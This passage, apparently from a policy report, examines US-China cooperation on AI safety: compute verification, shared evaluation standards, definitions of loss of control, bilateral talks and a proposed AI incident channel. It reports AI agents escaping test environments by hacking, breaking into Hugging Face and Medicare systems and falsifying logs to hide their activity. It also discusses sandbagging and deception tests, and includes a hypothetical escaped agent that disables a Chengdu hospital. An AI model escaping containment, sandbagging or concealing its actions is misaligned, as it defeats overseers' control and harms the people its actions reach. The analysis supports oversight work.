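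Estimates of the remaining work are fairly optimistic. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need only a few months to demonstrate their network device. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that checking compliance with rules for data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. It rates the prospects as much worse for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where governments would be very reluctant to accept detailed inspection.

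A demonstration in one country would not settle the question of trust. Bucknall and colleagues favour joint development for this reason, and Dong argues that it should start before the two governments trust each other. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is an encouraging example, but its two nuclear explosions took place at times and sites that the American and Soviet governments had agreed on in advance.

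### Whether the easiest research helps with alignment

A critic could object that the areas rivals can most easily share have little to do with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. None of the four areas covers new ways of training a model to have the right goals. A verifier may know how many chips trained a model without knowing what the model will do. A protocol records the best current practice, which may not be good enough.

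A method that changes how a model behaves often also changes what it can do, so the research closest to alignment may have some of the largest side effects on capabilities. Even an honestly reported test result may be misleading if the model noticed that it was being tested. Dong accepts that this makes AI harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, and wants continuous checks instead of a single certificate.

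Verification could reduce the danger of a misaligned system without solving alignment, because it would let rivals agree to slow down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs until developers can proceed safely. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries do not trust each other. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues more generally that the rules governments are willing to negotiate will depend largely on whether they can check compliance. A reliable way to measure computing power could therefore give alignment researchers more time, although it would not reveal a model's goals.

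The reply assumes that governments want such an agreement, or would if they could enforce it. The history of nuclear testing only partly supports this assumption. Better measurements helped the Senate approve an existing treaty, but some American officials had welcomed arguments about measurement as a way to avoid discussing a complete test ban.

Some work in these areas deals more directly with misaligned systems. Developers use monitoring programs to watch what an agent does and stop it if necessary. Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperation on testing these programs would not carry the same risks as testing the models themselves, although they place it under infrastructure, the area with the highest ratings. Researchers in two countries could, for example, build a deliberately disobedient agent from an older public model and see whether each side's monitors catch it. OpenAI's agents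 exchanged tens of thousands of messages before the company understood what they were doing, so better monitors would address a problem that has already occurred. The main drawback is that a detailed report of what a monitor misses would also show people how to evade it.

It is less clear whether rivals can share tests for deception. Casper and Mindermann prioritize finding models that hide their abilities or only pretend to share their developers' aims. Such tests need no knowledge of weapons, so they should expose fewer state secrets than the rating for evaluations suggests. But to find out whether a model is hiding an ability, testers have to draw it out, and Bucknall and colleagues consider the techniques for doing so among the most sensitive to share.

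## Common standards and tests for advanced models

Chinese and Western laboratories already test their models for some of the same dangers, sometimes with the same software, although no agreement requires them to. Under a shared standard, a laboratory in Shanghai and one in San Francisco would define "self-replication" the same way, use the same test for it and respond the same way if they found it. Bucknall and colleagues rated agreed procedures as the least risky subject for rivals to work on together, and tests as somewhat riskier.

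### From a definition to a response

A common standard first needs an agreed definition of the dangerous capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed research institute, defines self-replication strictly. An agent must copy its weights, application code and runtime software to another machine without human supervision, and the copy must work. More models would meet a definition that required copying only the weights.

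Both sides then have to run the same test. Suppose an agent succeeds in copying itself in 5% of its attempts. A laboratory that lets it try 10 times has a 40% chance of seeing at least one success, while one that lets it try 100 times has a 99% chance. The two could honestly report opposite results about the same model. A common test therefore has to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the time the agent gets.

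A threshold specifies which result should lead to which decision. For example, one success in 100 attempts might call for closer monitoring, while reliable success might call for a halt. Experts can't derive thresholds from the test alone, because the right threshold depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

The last element is an agreed response, such as a pause, which lets a developer be cautious without falling behind its rival, as long as both keep to the agreement. After the Hugging Face attack, the response would have to cover models still in testing as well as released ones.

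### Five documents compared

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks that define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that threshold. Each company chooses its own thresholds and tests. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories, and more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, governments also agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China did not sign the statement.

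The companies' frameworks were due in February 2025. In a comparison that November, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American group that campaigns on AI risk, listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for Z.AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Z.AI and Concordia AI later published Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which gives detailed advice to developers of open-weight models in general but does not commit Z.AI to anything.

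In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments at home through the AI Industry Alliance, a trade association. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses and disclose more about how the models work. The commitments resemble the Seoul text but do not include its promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

A framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025 sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes. To judge where a model falls relative to these lines, evaluators consider where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible.

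The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, covers a wider range of subjects in less technical detail. TC260, a committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, published it with the country's computer emergency response centre. Both bodies work under the internet regulator. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the framework is not binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the framework sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on the application, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use.

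Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is a current Western counterpart. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented its third version, which the company updated in April 2026. The framework relies on "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards.

| Document | Dangerous capability | Test | Threshold | Response |
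|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company decides | Each company decides | Each company sets its own | Hold the model back if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough |
| AI Industry Alliance commitments | Safety risks in general | Companies attack their own models | No common one | Manage the risks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Listed abilities, such as self-replication | Published experiments | Yellow and red lines | Stronger safeguards, then suspension |
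| Governance Framework 2.0 | Broad categories, including loss of control | Calls for an assessment system | Five risk levels | Measures suited to the level |
| Google DeepMind | Listed abilities in several fields | The company's own evaluations | Critical capability levels | Tighter security and a safety review |

Only the Shanghai framework and Google DeepMind's connect a particular ability to a test, a threshold and a response. Even these two could give different results for the same model, because their developers set the thresholds separately. The documents' similar structure would make a common standard easier to write, but they don't amount to one.

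### Loss of human control

Chinese government documents describe loss of control over AI in terms Western safety researchers would recognise. The first Governance Framework (2024) said future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a guiding principle. Google DeepMind's framework similarly addresses models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, change or shut them down.

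The documents differ more in how a developer would notice the danger. Framework 2.0 describes a scenario but no experiment to show whether a given model is close to it. Its risk levels also depend partly on how widely people use a system. An unreleased research model, the kind responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack, has few users.

According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April update merged misalignment with the risk from models that can carry out AI research. This makes sense if the worst outcomes require a system that can improve itself. But OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments by hacking, so a threshold for research skill might not give warning in time. The Shanghai researchers test for deception and self-replication separately, which seems safer while nobody knows which ability will matter most.

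Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks for open-weight models. They found no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights increases this risk more than a proprietary release would, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. The omission is surprising because nobody could withdraw a misaligned open-weight model after its release, and Tse and colleagues stress that a fix reaches only users who choose to install it. They do cover a related accident, in which users weaken a model's safety training by retraining it on harmless data.

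Even the term "loss of control" has no agreed definition. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reviewed definitions from AI, aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, and proposed a scale that runs from deviation through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. Chinese regulators have begun to make a similar distinction. A May 2026 policy lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins fit this practical sense better than the scenario of machines competing with humanity.

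China's experts also disagree about how urgent the larger danger is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk but gives it medium-to-low priority, because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) appears to treat it as more urgent. Its preface warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether this will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. An appendix sets out how to manage the risks of agents. Yet the framework's first priority is promoting AI innovation and development.

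### The Shanghai evaluation of 18 models

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory reported the results of testing 18 models against its yellow and red lines. Eight came from China (six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek) and ten from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirteen were open-weight. The researchers chose models of different sizes and generations, including both standard models and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

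They first measured general ability in areas such as coding and mathematics, then ran experiments in seven areas of risk. In the cyber tests, for example, a model had to break into a server and find hidden text, or analyse a software flaw and produce a working attack without help. Another experiment tested for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test to hide what it can do.

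| Area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models below the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Deception and scheming | Most below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most above the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | Researchers could not rule out that most were above the yellow line |
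| Collusion between agents | No rating |

No model crossed a red line. Newer models tended to have worse safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. The Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) says the laboratory "identified" biological and chemical risks in most models. This overstates the finding, because the researchers said they would need more detailed work before claiming that.

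The evaluation is good evidence that Chinese researchers look for misaligned behaviour and publish what they find, including unflattering results about Chinese models. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the best models were. Some of the American models tested, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, were smaller versions, and any model that successfully sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, would have looked safer on the other tests than it was. The laboratory had also helped to write the thresholds it applied.

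The reassuring result for cyberattacks was out of date within a year. The updated February 2026 edition of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* used more complex cyber scenarios and covered five of the original areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. It also examined how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and tested ways of reducing the risks. In August, Concordia AI reported that risk scores on its separate monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold (*AI Safety in China*).

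For part of the 2025 evaluation, the state-backed Shanghai laboratory tested American and Chinese models with Inspect, free software from the British government's AI Security Institute. It did so without a treaty or even a meeting. This modest form of cooperation makes some results easier to compare, and it cost Britain nothing beyond what it had already spent on the software.

### The institutes' network and the Chinese bodies

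The British institute belongs to a network that governments agreed to create at the Seoul summit. Its members include the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Kenya, several European countries and the European Union, but not China. In July 2025 members held a joint exercise on how to test agents, especially for leaks of sensitive information and weaknesses in cybersecurity. Such exercises mainly improve the tests, since members can discover why their results differ before a government relies on them. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

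Members of the network can test most Chinese models without China's participation, because anyone can download them. In August 2026, British testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed one of their closed test environments. But while China is absent, Chinese specialists can't help design the tests, so their government has less reason to accept the results. Members may also not see a Chinese model until thousands of people have downloaded it.

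China has a rough counterpart in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a single government institute with its own testers. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* recommends including its members in talks with the United States because they understand the technology and have access to officials. That would give Western testers someone to talk to, but the association can't order a Chinese company to hand over a model before release.

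Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and to bring national rules and standards closer together. It could help spread a safety test that already had wide support, but it seems a less promising place to settle a dispute over thresholds, since Washington may well distrust a body that China proposed and would host.

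Both countries take part in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and an American organisation runs its secretariat. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. Auditors can certify a company against it, but it has no criteria for which abilities make a model too dangerous to release.

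International standards of this kind still give the two sides some common ground. Tse and colleagues use a general ISO and IEC standard on risk assessment to explain how to identify the dangers of open-weight models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares Western developers' frameworks with international standards to help improve both. A committee that already has Chinese and American members could adopt terms and procedures for AI tests, even if it left the thresholds to governments.

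### National advantage, paper compliance and delay

A government can use a standard to favour its own companies. The American member of the institutes' network, for instance, has a mandate to promote American AI and resist foreign rules that would burden it. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* cites US government research in which common methods of bypassing a model's safeguards worked on DeepSeek's R1-0528 94% of the time, compared with 8% for comparable American systems. The finding may be correct, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask who chose the attacks. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested the same DeepSeek model in 2025. If the laboratory and the US government had used an agreed test, each could have checked the other's result.

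Z.AI has an interest too, since it releases its models as open weights and a strict standard for such models would hurt it most. Yet the framework it wrote with Concordia AI recommends lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because users can remove the safeguards. The framework also advises testers to retrain a model to find out the worst it could do. A company concerned only with its sales would probably not have endorsed this advice, though that doesn't prove Z.AI is impartial.

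It is harder to answer the objection that developers can meet a standard only on paper. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) checks such documents against 65 criteria from AI standards and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The check shows how much a framework promises, but a company could score well and then ignore its own framework. The number of companies with published frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), but safety did not necessarily improve at the same rate.

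The American and Chinese governments have both started to take a more direct role. An American order of June 2026 asks agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. The scheme concentrates on cybersecurity and rules out compulsory licences. China has begun drafting a compulsory national safety standard for AI agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI told The Standard would be the first in the world. Companies can't simply opt out of a compulsory standard, but its value depends on the quality of the test used to check compliance, and foreigners may not be able to see how strictly officials enforce it.

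In at least one case, a Chinese developer acted differently. In August 2026 Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model to selected security partners for testing, then opened wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Its later framework recommends this kind of staged release. However, the company said its reason was the risk of misuse, and there is no evidence that an international standard caused the decision.

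Standards also lag behind the models. TC260 has revised its framework every year since 2024, and Google DeepMind has published four versions of its own in two years. A typical ISO standard takes about three years to write, and by then developers have replaced the models it was written for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), with authors from Oxford, MIT, Stanford, Concordia AI and elsewhere, points out that many of the methods a standard would need don't exist yet.

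Part of the solution is to standardize only what changes slowly. An international committee could set the definitions and the rules for reporting tests, while a smaller group of testers updated the tasks every few months. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they change a model's training data, its design, the tools it can use or how they release it. Such a rule doesn't go out of date when a new model appears, though it would still depend on testers knowing what to look for.

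## Government talks and the AI incident channel

Laboratories can share tests without involving their governments, but if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, only the American government could say officially whether it had ordered an attack. American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in 2024 and resumed them in 2026. The most concrete result is a promise to set up an incident channel through which either government could warn or question the other about a serious AI incident.

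### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping approved the first talks at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes but was soon disappointed. The Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

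The former officials the newspaper names are all American, so this is mostly one side's account. The make-up of the delegations suggests a less hostile explanation. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House and the State Department led the American team and treated the talks as a specialised discussion of security risks. Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks. A delegation with that aim would naturally raise export controls, its main grievance.

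Sullivan also thought that Chinese officials did not expect AI to match the full range of human abilities soon, and that misalignment therefore seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is uninterested in such systems. He thinks it has fallen behind because it lacks computing power.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru. According to both governments' published accounts, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which goes further than the published wording. That wording would still allow an AI system to analyse satellite warnings or draft options for a president, as long as a person made the final decision.

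The Lima statement probably changed little in practice. Neither government is known to have planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and neither agreed to any inspections. Sullivan valued the statement as "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it didn't seem very interested.

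### The return of the subject in 2026

The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos. Officials and industry figures saw the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and health systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing that May.

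Trump and Xi met there on 14 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Five days after the meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent's protocol concerned misuse and would have done little about a model that escaped from its developer.

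Coordination of the AI talks had also passed mainly to the two countries' trade negotiators, according to a Reuters report cited in an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. Trade negotiators meet often and already know each other, which makes their channel fairly stable. However, according to the analysis, this change would probably pull the AI talks towards trade matters, including export controls. A dispute over tariffs or chips could also easily hold up work on safety.

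On 20 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent announced that the dialogue was established and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The next day he told CNBC that the two sides wanted to agree on the leading dangers, and he named "uncontrollable agents" first. Misaligned systems were now on the official agenda, at least on the American side. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and described them as part of consultations on the economy and trade.

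### The September texts

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. The White House published the results late on 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry issued its own version.

The American text announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The dialogue would next meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, announces a "China-US AI Dialogue" on the same subjects and a channel for "AI incidents", with the next exchange of the dialogue in November.

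The clearest difference between the two texts is what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept calling it AI. This matters little because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so both texts cover the same systems.

The texts leave out the more important details. Berkowitz says it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash would count, and who would staff the channel on each side. The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

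### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's report on the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentioned the dialogue and its aim of preventing misunderstandings but left out the testing, the channel and the warning.

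Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's opinion, but reports that both sides agreed on a plan for the wider relationship. The article does not mention the incident channel.

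Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). At a press briefing the next day, he called them "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026).

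Also on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that a human must be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". The second version is much weaker, because it would allow a commander to approve an operation and then let software choose the targets.

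No published text settles which version is right. VOA reports that the understanding is not in any written statement released after the talks, and Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. The understanding therefore rests on Bessent's word alone. The main commitments since 2024 have the following basis:

| Commitment | American basis | Chinese basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | Published text | Published text |
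| A dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Published text | Published text |
| An AI incident channel (September 2026) | Published text | Published text |
| Guardrails for AI (Shenzhen, 2026) | Trump's spoken remarks | None |
| Humans in military decisions (Shenzhen, 2026) | Bessent's spoken remarks | None |

It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Neither Xinhua's account nor the reported remarks of Trump and Bessent mention a separate meeting of officials or experts, and no one announced that the incident channel was working. The talks have required little of either country so far, but there is no public evidence that they have changed what any laboratory or ministry does.

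Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) quotes Trump as saying Xi will attend. Their main unfinished business is trade. According to AsiaOne, they still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and decide the future of their tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Beijing also wants to prevent further American export controls, after a new chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The presidents could use the summit to define their guardrails, but neither government has promised to do so.

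### What a working channel needs

A government can't warn another about an accident it hasn't heard of. Paul Triolo, the consultant who expected unauthorised access by agents to trigger warnings, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. OpenAI, for example, knew of the Medicare break-in for about four weeks before telling Australia, and a channel between governments would have carried no warning in that time unless Washington knew too. Bessent wants developers to be liable for what their agents do. That would give companies a reason to be careful, but it could also make them slower to admit an accident unless the law required them to report it.

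The governments then have to agree when to call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. The Medicare break-in would not have met that standard, since the Australian government considered its effect minor, but it would have counted under Triolo's suggestion. The American proposal covers incidents that could threaten national security, and it is debatable whether the break-in would qualify. A better threshold might include any incident that the other side could mistake for an attack, even if it has done little damage so far.

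The people answering also need enough technical knowledge to understand what they hear. Triolo suggested that dedicated staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. It is not obvious which institution should employ them in China, since the country's AI safety association has no authority over companies. Lim and Kok interviewed Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who wants named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. The categories would help staff decide when to involve their superiors. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

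It is much harder to provide evidence that nobody ordered an intrusion. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A developer could show the instructions it gave the agent and the agent's written reasoning, but a government could forge such records, and agents may tamper with them. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their activity at Hugging Face by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA.

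Even METR's investigators, working inside OpenAI, lacked some of the data, and in a crisis officials would have to judge an explanation within hours. It would help to agree in advance which records developers must keep and where to store them so that an agent can't alter them. Engineers are developing network recorders to verify AI agreements, and these might eventually serve this purpose too.

Finally, both sides need to protect their secrets. The victim reveals where its networks are weak when it reports an incident, and the developer reveals what its unreleased model can do when it explains what happened. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the governments protected this information. They could limit each message to what the other side needs to stop the damage. They could also agree not to use the information for spying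 or in trade disputes, though neither could easily check that the other complied.

### An escaped agent in a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an agent on a long programming task. The agent escapes its closed environment and looks for more computing power. It finds a badly protected server at a hospital in Chengdu and takes it over, which shuts down the patient records system. The hospital turns ambulances away, and a patient dies on the way to another hospital. Chinese investigators trace the activity to an American cloud company.

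Without a channel, the investigators know only that someone using American computers has disabled a hospital. The attacker could be a criminal or an intelligence agency, and this could be the first stage of a larger attack. The company may not have noticed anything, just as OpenAI at first missed both break-ins by its agents.

With an incident channel, a Chinese duty officer sends the times of the intrusion and the network addresses involved, and asks whether the American government knows about it. The American officer confirms receipt and promises another message within two hours. An immediate denial would be unwise, because the American officer can't yet know what happened and a false denial would discredit the next explanation.

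American officials then ask the cloud company which customer used those addresses. The customer finds the agent and stops it. The second message gives the time of the shutdown and lists the files and accounts the agent left on the hospital's computers, so technicians can remove them. It does not describe how the company trained the model, and the Chinese side does not have to send a plan of the hospital's network.

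The Chinese technicians can check some of this. If the activity stopped at the stated time and the list matches what they find, an accident becomes more plausible. This isn't proof, because a government that had finished an attack could send the same message. But a government preparing a larger attack would be reluctant to reveal its means of access and help the victim remove them.

The channel would give Beijing a reason to wait before retaliating and help the hospital recover sooner, though it would not save the patient. Even these benefits might be lost if the agent ran on an open-weight model, which no company could shut down everywhere. If the agent had entered a military hospital, Chinese officials might prefer not to admit the break-in.

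### Earlier hotlines

Journalists often compare the proposed channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The original hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teletype link, and its written messages gave each side time to translate accurately and think before replying. The two governments agreed to it in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive, and Nikita Khrushchev had one read out on the radio to save time. Operators staffed the link day and night and tested it every hour.

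The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. An AI incident channel would serve much the same purpose, letting one government explain an alarming event before the other misreads it. The explanation would be harder to give than Johnson's, though, because a government might not know what its own AI system was doing.

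The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. The two presidents had a direct line from 1998, but when American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, Lim and Kok recall. The American government called the bombing an accident, but many people in China did not believe it. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, and Chinese officials left the American ambassador's calls unanswered for hours. The two defence ministries agreed on their own telephone link in 2008, but in February 2023 the Chinese ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

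The problem in these cases was mostly political rather than technical. Chinese leaders seem to have used silence to show anger, or to have needed time to settle on a position before anyone could speak. A channel between technical staff might avoid some of this if the staff had standing permission to confirm basic facts. Using the channel for minor incidents would also help, by making it routine to answer. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking".

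### The sceptics and their opponents

Some sceptics think Beijing gains more from the talks than Washington does. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), said the year's summits had achieved Xi's goal of "dragging things out". Some also fear that China will present itself as the weaker party in AI and demand concessions in return for its cooperation, as many in Washington believe it did before joining the World Trade Organization.

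Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of American motives. According to Asia Times (2026), they said Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and would tighten its controls anyway. Washington did tighten them in November, so the prediction had some basis.

These suspicions are good reasons to keep the channel separate from trade bargaining, but weaker reasons to oppose the channel itself, because a warning about an escaped agent gives the other side little commercial advantage. Sun argues that the channel doesn't require the two countries to trust each other first and only acknowledges that both are vulnerable. This is a fair point about setting up the channel, but an official who receives an explanation from the other side still has to decide whether to believe it.

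Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, accepts that a notification system is readily achievable but questions whether the governments would use it effectively. He also told Lim and Kok that the plan leaves out the private sector and would do little to reduce competition between companies. Supporters can reply that a notification system can be useful without preventing incidents. However, governments would still need to hear about the incidents, and the warnings would have to come from inside the companies that Harjani says the plan leaves out.

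Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. He still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim is to discuss how each country sees those risks and what it can do about them within its own system.

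The most useful step the United States could take at home to support the incident channel would be to require developers to report accidents. Without that requirement, an American official might first learn of an escaped agent from Beijing. In Shenzhen, however, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI (VOA). A reporting requirement would still be a regulation, though it would restrict developers much less than limits on what they may build and would not need an international regulator.

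## Chip controls, copying disputes and disagreement over pace

In the autumn of 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI accidents with China while pushing through a rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* cites a Politico report for his part in the rule. Three disputes, over chips, the copying of American models and how fast anyone should build new ones, limit what the two countries can share about AI safety.

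### The rule on rented chips

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, tightened the rules. Its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, gave China's military modernisation as the reason.

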